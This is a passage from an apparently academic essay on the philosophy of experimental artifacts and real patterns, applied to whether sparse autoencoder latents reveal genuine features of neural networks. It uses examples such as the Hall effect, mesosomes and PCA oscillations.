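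To see McAllister's objection to prediction, suppose five more trials with lead give 327.3, 327.7, 327.4, 327.6 and 327.5. The flat line at 327.5 is now off by at most 0.2, down from 0.4 in the first five trials, while the alternation is off by as much as 0.5, up from 0.2. Most people would say that the alternation has failed, but McAllister would say that the new readings contain it too, with more noise, and that we need only revise our estimate of the noise. On his view, calling the alternation unreal because of the added noise would again make reality depend on an arbitrary limit.

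He objects to the compression test with a thought experiment. Suppose that a structure in the world produces pattern P, and that P gives the shortest description of some data. Now suppose that the structure remains, but someone changes the other causes so that a bogus pattern Q gives a shorter description of the new data. The test then selects Q, although the structure behind P is still operating. This shows that other causes can hide a real pattern, so a defender of Dennett shouldn't rely on compression in a single data set. It is less clear that Q is still bogus, because if someone arranged the other causes to make Q prominent, Q now has a cause.

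McAllister concludes that all patterns are real. He reasons that the world causes the whole of a data set, so something in the world must cause each component of it, including every pattern. He points out that scientists often find information in what others discarded as noise. Elizabeth Griffin, for instance, used the unwanted traces that atmospheric ozone had left in old measurements of starlight to study how ozone levels had changed during the twentieth century. McAllister leaves open how many structures in the world cause these patterns, since one structure might cause many. He suspects that every pattern has a separate structure, which would make the world what he calls "radically polymorphous".

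A defender of real patterns should deny the premise that every component of a data set has its own cause. If a meal costs £10, with £6 for food and £4 for drink, the total is also £7 plus £3, but nothing on the bill cost £7. Similarly, the causes of the lead readings determine every reading, and therefore what remains after we subtract the alternation, but none of those causes has to alternate.

McAllister replies that the pattern itself is the evidence for its cause. But any five numbers contain the alternation with some remainder, so it would be present whatever the world was like and can't be evidence for anything in particular. The size of the remainder is informative, but McAllister treats it as irrelevant. Griffin's case is different because the traces would have been absent without ozone.

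### Reconstruction and error in an SAE

An SAE also divides each activation h into a pattern, the reconstruction ĥ, and a remainder, the error e:

h = ĥ + e

Researchers set α or k to control how much error they accept, which amounts to stipulating a noise level in the way McAllister describes. In the earlier example of the activation (2, 1), their choice of α also determined whether the second direction counted as present. Two SAEs with different values of k may differ as Jones and Brown do, without either being wrong. The error may also contain something of interest, as the discarded part of the starlight did.

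Dennett's rule against naming each picture also applies to SAEs. An SAE with a separate latent for every activation in its training text could reconstruct each one perfectly with a single latent, but it would have found no pattern. A fair measure of compression therefore has to include the size of the dictionary. The dictionary that Gerasimov and colleagues trained on GPT-2 contains about 12.6 million numbers (16,384 directions of 768 numbers each), so it saves space only if the same directions are reused across a great many activations.

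McAllister's investigators, however, can pick out any pattern by any criterion. SAE researchers lose this freedom once they fix the architecture, the dictionary size and the penalty, because the training loss then ranks every possible dictionary. Nearly all ways of dividing up the activations score badly. As in Brading's example of Newton's first law, it is a fact about the activations that some dictionary can achieve a low loss with only a few active latents. But researchers still choose the loss, and the loss singles out one dictionary only under certain conditions.

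A bigger difference is that activations are a stage in the network's computation as well as a record of it, because later layers use them to produce the output. McAllister assumes that patterns in data are our only access to structures in the world, but a researcher can remove one latent's contribution, run the rest of the network and see what changes, much as the astronomers could stop using the oven. Two dictionaries that reconstruct the activations equally well may give different results on this test. The high-variance direction that Braun and colleagues studied, for example, was a prominent pattern in the activations but had little effect on what the network did next. A change in the output is harder to interpret than the absence of one, since removing an arbitrary direction can also change the output. The change supports a claim about a particular latent only if it is what we would expect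 from the latent's supposed meaning, and if removing other directions of similar size does not produce it.

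## Created phenomena and experimental artifacts

Every latent exists because somebody trained an SAE. Physicists also study effects that occur only in special equipment, so this is no reason to dismiss latents. Ian Hacking argues in "The creation of phenomena", a chapter of *Representing and Intervening* (1983), that scientists often create the phenomena their theories then explain. If he is right, a latent could be a product of the method and still reveal something about the network.

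### Hacking on the Hall effect

Hacking uses "phenomenon" to mean a noteworthy regularity that people can discern. He thinks only a few phenomena, such as the motions of the planets, are there for anyone to observe. Physicists mostly study what they call effects, which are often named after the person who first produced them. In *Speculation, Calculation and the Creation of Phenomena* (1991), he ranks producing stable phenomena above the other purposes of experiments, including testing theories and generating data.

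His main example is the Hall effect, which Edwin Hall, a student in Baltimore, found in 1879. James Clerk Maxwell had written that a magnet pushes on the wire that carries a current, not on the current itself. Hall doubted this, and *Discovery of Hall effect* (1979) describes how an article by the Swedish physicist Erik Edlund gave him further grounds for doubt. He sent a current along a strip of gold leaf in a magnetic field at right angles to the leaf, and found a small voltage between the strip's two edges. As the American Physical Society explains, the field pushes the moving charges sideways, so an excess of charge builds up along one edge. The voltage is

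V_H = IB / (nqt)

where I is the current, B is the strength of the field, n is the number of mobile charges per unit of volume, q is the charge on each, and t is the thickness of the strip. For gold leaf 0.1 micrometres thick, a current of 0.1 amperes and a field of 1 tesla, V_H is about 0.1 millivolts. In a gold sheet one millimetre thick it would be 10,000 times smaller. With the Earth's magnetic field in place of a strong magnet, it would be about 20,000 times smaller. People were unlikely to come across it by chance.

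Keyser (2017), in *Experimental effects and causal representations*, quotes Hacking's claim that the Hall effect, which most of us would say Hall discovered, "does not exist outside of certain kinds of apparatus", at least in a pure state. Moving charges meet magnetic fields in many places in nature, but other forces usually act on them at the same time. Hall's arrangement kept those other forces small enough for one regularity to appear by itself. Hacking also thinks talk of repeating experiments is misleading, because experimenters mostly improve them until the phenomenon appears regularly.

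### What the experimenter creates

Hacking accepts that the Hall effect would occur anywhere in nature that had the same arrangement and no interfering causes, so his claim that Hall created the effect is ambiguous. On a weak reading, gold was always disposed to develop this voltage under these conditions, just as a glass can be fragile before anyone drops it, and Hall produced the first clean instance. On a strong reading, Hall brought the regularity itself into existence.

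The American philosopher Charles Peirce thought of phenomena in the weaker way. *Facts-Well-Put* (Baird and Nordmann, 1994) quotes a passage in which he says that experimentalists use terms like "Hall's phenomenon" for what will happen to anyone who fulfils certain conditions, not for a particular past event. Hacking's own concession also supports this view. If a suitable arrangement would have produced the voltage in 1800, then it was already true in 1800 that such arrangements produce it, and Hall didn't make it true.

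The weak reading can still be a substantial claim. In a lecture printed in *The Shape of Experiment*, Hacking discusses Bose–Einstein condensates, in which many atoms share the lowest possible energy state. Einstein predicted them in the 1920s, but nobody made one from a cold gas until 1995, when groups in Boulder and at MIT cooled atoms to a tiny fraction of a degree above absolute zero. About ten years later, Hacking estimated that more than 150 teams had done it. Since even empty space is about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, gases may never have been in this state anywhere before 1995. But the physicists didn't decide how the cold atoms would behave. Whether atoms can share a single state depends on whether they are bosons, which can, or fermions, which can't.

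Some regularities come entirely from the apparatus. For example, in a TopK SAE with k = 64, 64 latents fire on every token, whichever network the activations came from. We learn nothing about the network from that number, because researchers chose it. But they didn't choose which 64 latents fire on a given token, so we might learn something about the network from those.

Bogen and Woodward object in a footnote that Hacking's description fits data better than phenomena. They grant that physicists manufacture some phenomena, including some in particle accelerators, but deny that phenomena in general are manufactured.

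Bogen and Woodward's objection conflates being rare outside the laboratory with depending on one particular set-up. Hall's individual readings were data in their sense, since each depended on his particular strip, magnet and meter. The Hall voltage is also rare outside laboratories, but it depends on only a few causes, and anyone who arranges them will get it, in copper or silicon as well as gold. That makes it a phenomenon by Bogen and Woodward's own account. Hacking doesn't confuse the effect with data either, since he lists generating data as a separate purpose of experiments. The objection works better against his claim that natural phenomena are scarce, since lead also melts outside laboratories.

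### When instruments and theories fit each other

Bas van Fraassen, a philosopher who doubts that science can tell us about things nobody can observe, also thinks that some instruments produce new phenomena. Keyser explains that van Fraassen calls these "engines of creation" and distinguishes them from instruments that represent natural relations and instruments that imitate natural processes. One of his examples is Otto von Guericke's ball of sulphur, which glowed when someone spun and rubbed it. Similar glows occur in nature, but this connection between sulphur, rotation, friction and light was new.

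Van Fraassen extends this to microscopes. He regards the image as a new observable thing that the microscope produces, not as a view of something too small to see. This makes it hard to say what is wrong with a misleading image, which is also a new observable thing. *Experimental Artifacts and Scientific Realism*, the abstract for a talk at Washington University in St. Louis, raises this difficulty for van Fraassen's general position. It argues that scientists avoid artifacts because they want contact with reality, and that we can't restate this aim as a wish for theories that agree with what people observe.

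Keyser distinguishes taking a measurement, which aims to represent something natural, from making one, which aims to produce an effect. He argues that produced effects can still teach us about causes, because experimenters can change the conditions and find out what the effect depends on. An effect that persists when they prepare the specimen differently is more likely to reflect what they are studying, while one that comes and goes with the preparation may come from their equipment.

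In his 1992 paper on the self-vindication of the laboratory sciences, Hacking made the bolder claim that as a laboratory science matures, scientists adjust its theories, apparatus and methods of analysis until they fit one another. When a result disagrees with a theory, they can revise the theory, rebuild the detector or change their account of how the detector works. In the neutral-current episode, for example, the physicists at NAL thinned the shielding and later reconsidered how particles pass through steel. The theories that survive fit the phenomena that the apparatus produces, partly because scientists have adjusted both the theories and the apparatus.

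*Did Hacking Convert?*, by Iseda, quotes Hacking as saying that his thesis that phenomena are created is compatible with almost everything significant that realists and anti-realists assert. On this view, accepting the thesis doesn't require denying that science describes the world. Hacking also recalled that in 1981 he had thought of the photoelectric effect as something created in a pure state, but not electrons, which he believed in because physicists can use them as tools.

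How much researchers can adjust an experiment depends on the equipment. In a review of Peter Galison's book on how experiments end, Hacking (1990) remarked that a physicist could easily modify any part of a hand-made device on a desk, whereas the huge installations of modern physics largely determine in advance which data are possible. SAEs are closer to the hand-made device, because researchers can change the penalty, the dictionary size or the labelling method until the latents look sensible. Sensible latents are therefore weaker evidence about the network than they would be if researchers had fixed every setting beforehand.

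Adjustment has limits. In some metals, including zinc, the Hall voltage has the opposite sign to the one moving electrons should produce. No legitimate change to the apparatus removed this, and physicists could not explain it until they applied quantum theory to metals in the late 1920s. A stable effect also doesn't always need a theory that fits it. Baird and Nordmann describe the pulse glass, a sealed tube with a bulb at each end, emptied of air and partly filled with water or alcohol. The liquid boils when someone holds a bulb in their hand. This puzzled Benjamin Franklin, who wrote about it in 1768. James Watt explained it with a theory of steam that physicists later gave up, but the liquid boiled in the same way throughout.

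### What makes a result an artifact

Hacking is willing to call some laboratory products unreal. In *Building and causing*, an earlier chapter of the same book, he mentions a network of fibres that biologists regularly see in images of cells prepared in a certain way. The network looks and stains like chromatin, the material in a cell's nucleus, but it comes from the chemical that biologists use to preserve the cell. He calls it "only an artifact". Yet the network, like the Hall effect, is regular and created by a laboratory procedure.

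The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that experimental scientists sometimes use "artifact" for results that are not manifestations of natural phenomena. This definition separates created phenomena from artifacts only if we already know whether a created phenomenon such as the Hall effect counts as natural. Feest (2022), in *Data quality, experimental artifacts, and the reactivity of the psychological subject matter*, instead defines an artifact as the conclusion of an unsound inference from data. Researchers draw this inference because they wrongly believe their data are reliable. An experimental result, in her account, is also the conclusion of an inference from data. Experiments usually need artificial conditions, which are not a fault in themselves.

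Her main example is a 1988 psychology experiment by Strack and colleagues. Some participants held a pen between their teeth, which uses the muscles for smiling, and others held it with their lips. The first group rated cartoons as slightly funnier. The psychologists inferred that using the smiling muscles can increase amusement even when people don't realise they are smiling. This inference is sound only if the pen moved the right muscles, the ratings measured felt amusement, and nothing else caused the difference. For example, if participants had guessed the experiment's purpose and tried to be helpful, the same ratings would have been an artifact.

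The later history of this experiment shows that an unstable effect may still be real. In 2016, researchers repeated the experiment in 17 laboratories and did not find the effect, but they had told participants that a camera was filming them. Another group then ran the experiment with and without this announcement, and found the effect only without it. Being watched may interfere with a real but delicate response. Feest accepts that an effect must be repeatable to serve as evidence, but argues that repeating it doesn't show that the inference from it is sound.

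In their paper "Experimental Artefacts", the philosopher Carl Craver and the anthropologist Talia Dan-Cohen propose a two-part definition of experimental artifacts. According to WashU's *One researcher's artifact is another's result*, the project began when Dan-Cohen watched biologists at a laboratory in Princeton argue for months with a reviewer who called their main result an artifact. The biologists had built something new from biological parts, didn't know exactly how it worked, and thought they didn't need to know.

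The first part of the definition is causal. An instrument should connect what researchers observe to what they want to learn about, and an artifact arises when some other process disrupts that connection. The second part is pragmatic, because the right connection depends on what researchers want to learn. Kidney stones, for example, produce sparkles on an ultrasound image. An anatomist who wants to know what a kidney looks like should ignore the sparkles, since no kidney contains them, but a doctor looking for stones can use them as a sign that something is scattering the sound.

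Putting these ideas together gives a definition that applies to results rather than conclusions:

A result is an artifact with respect to a claim when researchers take it as evidence that the system has a certain property, but the method, rather than that property, produced it.

The same result can be an artifact for one claim and good evidence for another. An effect can therefore be both a created phenomenon and an artifact, since the first term describes how the effect came to occur and the second describes a mistake about its cause. The fibrous network in Hacking's example is both, because anyone can produce it with the right chemical but it is not chromatin.

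Both can also turn up in one reading. In practice, the two contacts that measure a Hall voltage are never exactly opposite each other, so the meter also picks up a little of the ordinary voltage along the strip. Suppose that it shows 0.15 millivolts. To separate the parts, the experimenter reverses the magnetic field, which reverses the Hall voltage but leaves the ordinary voltage as it was. If the meter now shows −0.05, then

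Hall voltage = (0.15 − (−0.05)) / 2 = 0.10

contact error = (0.15 + (−0.05)) / 2 = 0.05

People produced both parts of the measured voltage by setting up the experiment. But the Hall voltage depends on how charges move in gold, and physicists can use its size and sign to work out how many mobile charges a material has and whether they are positive or negative. The other 0.05 millivolts depends on where somebody put the contacts, and it would be an artifact if the experimenter reported it as part of the Hall effect.

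### Mesosomes

Mesosomes, folds that biologists once took for parts of bacteria, are a harder case, because for years nobody knew which part of the procedure to reverse. Biologists usually prepared cells for the electron microscope with chemical fixatives, meant to hold the cells' structures in place. Around 1967, Nanne Nanninga, a microscopist in Amsterdam, began to use freeze-fracture instead, which involves freezing cells and breaking them open. In *Molecular Cytology of ‘Little Animals’*, Nanninga recalls that the frozen bacteria had no visible mesosomes, but that mesosomes appeared when he treated the bacteria with the fixative osmium tetroxide before freezing them. *The Bacterial Nucleoid*, recollections by a scientist who worked in the same laboratory, gives the same account. Nanninga met disbelief and sometimes hostility at conferences. He ended his 1971 paper by saying only that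 "some care is needed" with chemically fixed material, which was milder than what he thought.

Philosophers have used the episode to argue about robustness, the agreement between different methods that Brading also relies on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* gives the usual reason for trusting it, that different instruments are unlikely to produce the same artifact by coincidence. Nicolas Rasmussen argued in 1993 that mesosomes refute this reasoning, because for about 15 years microscopists had found support for them in specimens prepared in various ways. Culp's reply, *Defending Robustness* (1994), argues that a fuller reading of the research shows the opposite, because the more robust body of data eventually counted against mesosomes, and microscopists were right to rely on it.

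Hudson (1999), in *Mesosomes*, rejects both robustness and Culp's account of what the microbiologists did. He thinks they used "reliable process reasoning", meaning they worked out which procedures were reliable and believed the results of those procedures.

Hudson seems closer to the truth about Nanninga's comparison, which didn't depend on how many methods agreed. Ten preparations that all use a damaging fixative will agree because they share the same source of error. But the comparison wasn't decisive by itself. A defender of mesosomes could say that freezing destroys them and osmium tetroxide protects them, which would also explain what Nanninga saw. To answer this, biologists needed independent reasons to think that freezing disturbs membranes less than chemicals do, and they now have them. *Loose Morphology and High Dynamism of OSER Structures*, a paper on membranes inside cells, describes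 rapid freezing as the most reliable method of fixation and lists other structures that chemical fixatives distort or produce, such as large bubbles of membrane in sea-urchin eggs.

Biologists no longer believe that mesosomes are organs of healthy bacteria, but these artifacts still seem to be informative as evidence of damage. *Diaphorin, a Polyketide Produced by a Bacterial Symbiont of the Asian Citrus Psyllid* reports an experiment on bacteria grown with or without diaphorin, a toxic substance. Structures like mesosomes were common in the treated cells and inconspicuous in the untreated ones. Other researchers have seen the same with antibiotics. If both groups of cells went through the same preparation, the preparation can't explain the difference between them, so the structures probably indicate that diaphorin had already altered the membrane.

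### Oscillations from principal component analysis

Chemicals produced mesosomes by changing the specimen, but analysis can also produce an artifact from accurate measurements. Principal component analysis (PCA) summarises a large set of measurements with a few directions, called components. The first component is the direction along which the measurements vary most. Each later component is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the earlier ones. When neuroscientists apply PCA to recordings of brain activity over time, the components often look like waves, which suggests that the activity oscillates. In 2023, Maxwell Shinn showed that PCA also yields waves from signals that don't oscillate, if they are smooth or are shifted copies of one another.

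A small example shows how this happens. Draw six independent random numbers, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and add each number to the next one. This gives five values, which can stand for brain activity at five moments. Now repeat this for thousands of trials. Neighbouring values tend to be similar because they have one random number in common, but nothing in the procedure oscillates. Each value has a variance of 2, neighbours have a covariance of 1, and all other pairs have a covariance of 0. For this pattern, the components are exact sine waves. The first three, ignoring their overall length, are

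(0.5, 0.87, 1, 0.87, 0.5)

(0.87, 0.87, 0, −0.87, −0.87)

(1, 0, −1, 0, 1)

The first three principal components are half a wave, a whole wave and a wave and a half, and they account for 37%, 30% and 20% of the variance. If we skip the addition and use five of the original random numbers, every direction has the same variance, so PCA does not favour waves. The waves come from the similarity between neighbouring moments, which almost any slowly changing signal would have.

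The PCA result is correct, since the waves are the directions of greatest variance. They are also a good sign that the signal is smooth. They are artifacts only when taken as evidence that the brain activity oscillates.

Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, point out that very different sets of measurements can have similar components. They recommend more flexible methods in some cases. For instance, PCA can't find the true causes if they don't lie at right angles, but a method without that restriction may. SAEs have this advantage because their dictionary directions can be at any angle. But Dyer and Kording warn that flexible methods have their own problems. jPCA, a variant of PCA that neuroscientists designed to look for rotating patterns of activity, can find rotations that don't exist. An SAE replaces PCA's right angles with an assumption about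 sparsity, which could mislead researchers in the same way.

### The counterfactual test

In each of these cases, researchers can ask whether the method would have given the same result if the system had lacked the property. PCA would have produced waves even from brain activity that was smooth but did not oscillate, so the waves are poor evidence of oscillation. The Hall voltage is better evidence of mobile charges, because a material without them would not produce a sideways voltage that reverses with the field.

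The answer is usually a matter of degree, which we can express as a ratio:

probability of the result if the property is present / probability of the result if it is absent

Suppose that PCA yields waves from 95% of recordings that contain an oscillation and from 90% of smooth recordings that don't, a ratio of about 1.06. A neuroscientist who gave an oscillation a 50% probability before seeing waves should then raise it to 51%. If only 5% of the recordings without oscillations yielded waves, the ratio would be 19 and the probability would rise to 95%. How clear or regular the waves look affects the result only if it changes these two percentages.

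A result that fails this test may still be true. If some bacterium really had folds like mesosomes, osmium tetroxide might show them, but it would have shown folds even if there were none. The image would be correct by luck, and biologists would need another method to learn that it was correct. Failing the test therefore removes a reason to believe in the property but is not evidence against it.

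The test also depends on choosing comparison data that lacks only the property in question. To test whether oscillations produce the waves that PCA finds in brain recordings, the right comparison is a signal that is just as smooth as the recordings but doesn't oscillate. Using independent random numbers instead could wrongly suggest that oscillations are responsible, because PCA yields no consistent waves from them. Those numbers lack smoothness as well as oscillation, and the waves in the recordings came from smoothness.

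To find out whether a latent that fires on percent signs reflects something the network learned, researchers can train an SAE on a network with random weights. But besides having learned nothing about percentages, the random network may have differently distributed activations, and an SAE could respond to that difference too. A better comparison would keep the overall statistics of the activations and remove only the supposed feature, but researchers would then have to say what a feature is.

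## What a feature could be, and what each answer predicts

Before asking whether latents reveal features of a network, we need to decide what counts as data. In SAE work, both the activations and the trained dictionary could fit Bogen and Woodward's definition of data.

### Activations or dictionaries as data

On one reading, the activations are the data and the latents are the phenomena. Each activation depends on many local details, including the token, the words before it and the topic. A latent that fires on percent signs picks out something that recurs across many of these contexts, much as lead's melting point recurs across trials. The SAE then corresponds to the chemist's averaging. This reading also fits Glymour's preference for speaking only of samples and populations, since the recorded activations are a sample of those the network would compute on all text of the same kind.

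One objection is that an activation is the network's state rather than an instrument's reading of it, so it resembles the lead more than the thermometer reading. Another is that a phenomenon shouldn't depend on the random seed of the analysis, but many latents do.

Inferring latents from activations is also an inverse problem. *The Interplay of Data, Models, and Theories in Machine Learning*, by Norelli, Votsis and Williamson, gives an example from Lusk, in which atmospheric scientists infer the concentrations of gases from the light they absorb. Very different concentrations can produce nearly the same spectrum, so the scientists use theory to calculate the spectrum each candidate would produce. Different dictionaries can likewise rebuild the same activations, so even a perfect record of the activations wouldn't be enough to choose between them.

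The alternative is to treat a whole trained dictionary L as one reading:

L = f(network, size, seed, architecture, text)

This has the same form as Woodward's formula for the melting point, with the network in place of the lead. The phenomenon is whatever stays the same in L when researchers vary the arguments other than the network. It should also change when they substitute a sufficiently different network, because otherwise we could learn nothing about this network from it.

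Suppose researchers train a sparse autoencoder three times with different seeds, and each run gives a dictionary of four latents. All three dictionaries have latents for percent signs and for French, and each has two that the others lack. If latents are phenomena, the researchers have found eight phenomena. If dictionaries are readings, they have good evidence for two phenomena and have yet to explain the other six latents.

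The formula also separates sources of change that are easy to confuse. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026) describes an experiment that keeps a trained SAE fixed and compresses the network by storing its weights less precisely. Any change in how the latents fire must then come from the network.

But "whatever stays the same" is vague unless we specify how far the settings may vary. No feature would stay the same across every possible setting, because a dictionary with one latent, or one trained only on weather reports, would have almost nothing in common with the others. Researchers therefore have to choose a reasonable range, which raises McAllister's worry about stipulation in a new form. A real but rare feature may also fail to stay the same, because it appears only with the right training text.

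The assignment can depend on the purpose. Physicists counted events in bubble-chamber photographs and then used the counts as data, and a dictionary can serve as data in the same way, as a processed record of activations. For questions about stability, though, it is more useful to treat the dictionary as the reading, because the formula lists what researchers should vary.

### How an SAE differs from a thermometer

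Dictionaries from different runs can't be averaged directly the way thermometer readings can. Suppose one run learns the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another learns the same two in the opposite order. Averaging the two first latents gives (0.5, 0.5), which is in neither dictionary, and averaging the two second latents gives the same result. Researchers therefore have to match the latents first, which means deciding what counts as the same latent.

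*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) uses two rules for matching latents, both with the usual similarity threshold of 0.7. One rule finds the largest set of one-to-one pairs. The stricter rule keeps a pair only if neither latent has another candidate, meaning another latent that meets the threshold. Suppose a latent for animals has a similarity of 0.75 to both a dog latent and a cat latent in a larger dictionary, and none of the three has any other candidate. The first rule pairs the animal latent with either the dog latent or the cat latent, and the stricter rule leaves it unmatched.

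The scatter also has a different source. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that researchers can observe a neural network exactly and repeat an experiment on it perfectly. The chemist's readings vary because of disturbances that nobody has fully identified, whereas an SAE researcher sets every argument of f. Training again with the same seed should give the same dictionary, apart from rounding differences in the hardware. Dictionaries differ between seeds because training starts from different random weights and can end at different solutions with similar losses.

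This removes the chemist's reason for expecting errors to cancel, which is that small, independent disturbances scatter readings around one true value. Different random seeds may instead lead to several dictionaries that fit equally well. Their average would then describe none of them, even after matching their features.

Every SAE assumes sparsity, so we can't detect an error in that assumption by checking whether runs agree. If a network represented a thousand properties weakly in every activation, two SAEs that each use only 64 features per activation (k = 64) might still agree closely.

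Changing the architecture tests some other assumptions. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) work out what three SAE designs assume about how concepts are arranged in a network. A ReLU latent fires on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates that concept from the rest. JumpReLU, which sets values below a learned threshold to zero, has the same limitation. A TopK latent can isolate concepts that differ in angle, but a TopK SAE allows the same number of active latents for every input, which suits concepts that all take up the same number of dimensions. Hindupur and colleagues built an SAE without these restrictions, and it detected concepts that the others missed. It still produced sparse codes, so the comparison did not test the assumption of sparsity that all four designs share.

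### A definite list of features

"Feature" can mean a part of the network, such as a direction, or a property of the text, such as being in French. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) calls the first a vehicle and the second its content. The simplest view of SAEs is that a network has a definite list of vehicles and that an SAE's dictionary estimates that list.

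Peng and colleagues develop this view into what they call the atomic theory. They assume that every activation is a sum of at most K directions from a fixed list, and that the inputs combine these directions in enough different ways. Under these assumptions, they prove that no other dictionary of the same size can rebuild every activation exactly with at most K active latents. A smaller dictionary would need at least 2K active latents for some inputs.

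They compare a dictionary to a vocabulary. Someone who always sees a certain tree beside a pavement could invent one word for the pair. Describing a tree alone would then take two words, the invented one and another meaning "without the pavement", instead of just "tree". Separate words for trees and pavements therefore make it possible to describe many different scenes more briefly.

Real SAEs are probably too small to hold the whole list. Peng and colleagues prove that, under further assumptions, a larger dictionary recovers more of the list, starting with the features most frequent in the training text. The frequent latents of a small dictionary should therefore reappear in all larger ones, and dictionaries trained on different texts should share the features that are frequent in both.

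The theory also predicts that feature splitting can reverse. Suppose a network has separate directions for pets, dogs and cats, and activates "pet" whenever it activates "dog" or "cat". With one latent, an SAE learns a mixture that fires on all pets. With two, it learns "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", and no latent fires on every pet. With three, it can learn each direction separately, and the general latent returns. The third latent helps because the strengths of "pet" and "dog" can vary separately, so no single mixture fits every text about dogs. An SAE that allows too few latents to be active at once may never separate the directions.

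Defenders of a definite list also have to explain why runs with different seeds find different latents. They could say that each run finds only part of the list. If every run found a random 30%, two runs would share about 30% of their latents, as Paulo and Belrose's did. The list would then have about 437,000 entries (131,000 divided by 0.3). Ten runs together would find 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%, of it, so further runs would add little. Under the atomic theory, the runs should also overlap most on features that occur often.

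If each run found a different part of a real list of features, the dictionaries would disagree even though every latent in them was correct. *Case Study*, an assessment of SAE features on a website about validity in mechanistic interpretability, argues that an instrument that doesn't give the same result twice can't give a valid one. That is too strong for a dictionary, because each of its thousands of latents is a separate claim.

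Lewis Smith, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team but writing in a personal capacity, criticised an ambitious version of this view, which he called the strong feature hypothesis. He accepts that networks represent many things as directions. Under the strong hypothesis, they represent everything relevant to their computations this way, and each direction has one meaning that people can understand. If this were true, a long enough catalogue of features would describe the network completely.

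Smith doubts that the world divides into simple concepts for the network to represent. "Dog" might be one concept or a collection of breeds. He also points out that a program may use a counter to track how many times it has repeated a step. The counter matters to the computation but corresponds to nothing in the input or output, so nobody could label it by reading the text on which it is active.

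His most radical objection is that a system can act on knowledge that it doesn't represent explicitly. AlphaZero, a chess program, may choose one move over another because a long search through later positions favoured it. No part of the program has to represent the reason for the choice.

The counter and the chess program are both compatible with a definite list. The counter could be on the list even if nobody could name it, and the chess program suggests that the list wouldn't explain everything. Another of Smith's examples is a bigger problem for SAEs. In it, a network represents coloured shapes with three directions for colour and three for shape. A large SAE might learn nine latents, one for each combination, instead of the six directions the network uses.

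Sparsity can make this worse, because only one of the nine latents has to be active for each shape, compared with two of the six directions. The atomic theory avoids this result by assuming that strengths vary freely. If the strength of "red" can change while that of "square" stays the same, a single "red square" latent can't rebuild all the activations exactly. So the disagreement depends partly on whether a network represents colour and shape by degrees or only as present or absent.

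### Subspaces and curved sets

Another view is that the network's real structure consists of larger geometric objects, which latents cut into pieces. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), several of whom work at the interpretability company Goodfire, develop this idea in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* They point to concepts that vary continuously or in cycles, such as temperature, colour and the days of the week. The activations for these concepts lie on curves or curved surfaces. They call these shapes manifolds, though they leave open whether real activations satisfy the strict mathematical definition.

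In their model, an activation is a sum of points, one from each of a few sets:

h = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₛ

If every set is a straight ray from the origin, each point is a direction multiplied by a strength, and the model reduces to a definite list of directions. If some sets are curved, an SAE can represent each one either with a small group of latents that together span the space containing it, or with latents that each cover one region of it. Bhalla and colleagues find that SAEs often mix the two, which makes the shape hard to see from individual latents.

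Suppose the days of the week lie on a circle of radius 1 around the origin. As in the earlier plane example, three latents 120° apart can reconstruct every point, and so can the same three rotated by 60°, although no latent in one set matches any in the other. Different seeds could therefore produce different latents that reconstruct the same circle.

This explanation of instability works only when the latents cover a set coarsely. If seven latents are spaced evenly around the circle, rotating them all by any angle leaves each new direction within 26° of an old one, a cosine of at least 0.90, so all seven would match. Tiling could still explain many failures to match if the sets have more dimensions, because covering them finely takes far more latents.

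The circle also explains why steering with one latent might work badly. Neighbouring days are about 51° apart, so adding the full Thursday direction to a Wednesday activation gives a vector of length 1.8, well outside the circle of radius 1. Moving the activation around the circle would change the day without producing an unusual activation.

Latents that tile the same set may have similar directions, which could help an SAE user recognise the set. Anthropic noted in 2024 that nearby points on such a set are nearly parallel, but suspected that networks may embed these sets in more complicated ways that keep the points distinct. Bhalla and colleagues instead look for latents that tend to fire together or to exclude one another.

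Peng and colleagues reply that curved shapes are compatible with a definite list of features. Separate features can trace a curve if their strengths vary together, just as a point moves in a circle when its two coordinates follow a sine and a cosine. A circle in the activations therefore doesn't show whether the network has one circular feature or several straight ones. It would help to know whether the network ever uses the supposed components separately.

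### Useful descriptions

Some researchers question whether there is a single correct decomposition. Williams and colleagues observe that biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs and cells without treating only one of these levels as real. They recommend judging a decomposition by how well it helps people understand, predict and intervene for a particular purpose. On this view, feature splitting is a problem only if you assume that one level of detail must be the true one. Dennett's account of real patterns is similar, because it allows two people to profit from different patterns in the same series.

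Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts*, offer a more practical version, though they don't deny that features are real. They argue that SAEs do poorly when the user already knows the concept, as when detecting mentions of basketball players or making a model discuss a certain bridge. Simpler methods did better in the evaluations they review, partly because an SAE's reconstruction contains no more information than the original activation, and usually less. But an SAE can produce a list of candidate concepts that nobody specified beforehand, such as properties of headlines that predict how many people will click on them.

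Success at that task doesn't show that the network uses the latent. A latent might predict clicks because it tracks a pattern in headlines that has little effect on the network's output. So anyone who judges latents by their usefulness has to say whether they want to learn about the text or the network.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi require an explanation of a network to match its activations at each layer, not only its outputs, because two algorithms can give the same outputs by different steps. They also argue that each network has a unique underlying explanation, which researchers try to uncover. They compare features to subatomic particles, which physicists have to infer from what they can observe. A pluralist can accept the requirement to match activations and still expect several descriptions to meet it at different levels of detail.

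Three of the researchers who wrote about discovering concepts later proposed the atomic theory. The two views are compatible, because a latent can be both useful and an estimate of something real. They conflict only when someone claims that a feature is nothing more than a useful latent.

### Joint products of network and instrument

Features could instead belong to the network and the SAE together, as Hacking's account of created phenomena suggests. The Hall voltage depends on the number of mobile charges in gold and on the thickness of the strip, so it isn't a property of either alone. Similarly, a latent might be what a certain network yields under a certain penalty, dictionary size and training text. It would still tell us something about the network, because another network would yield a different latent under the same conditions.

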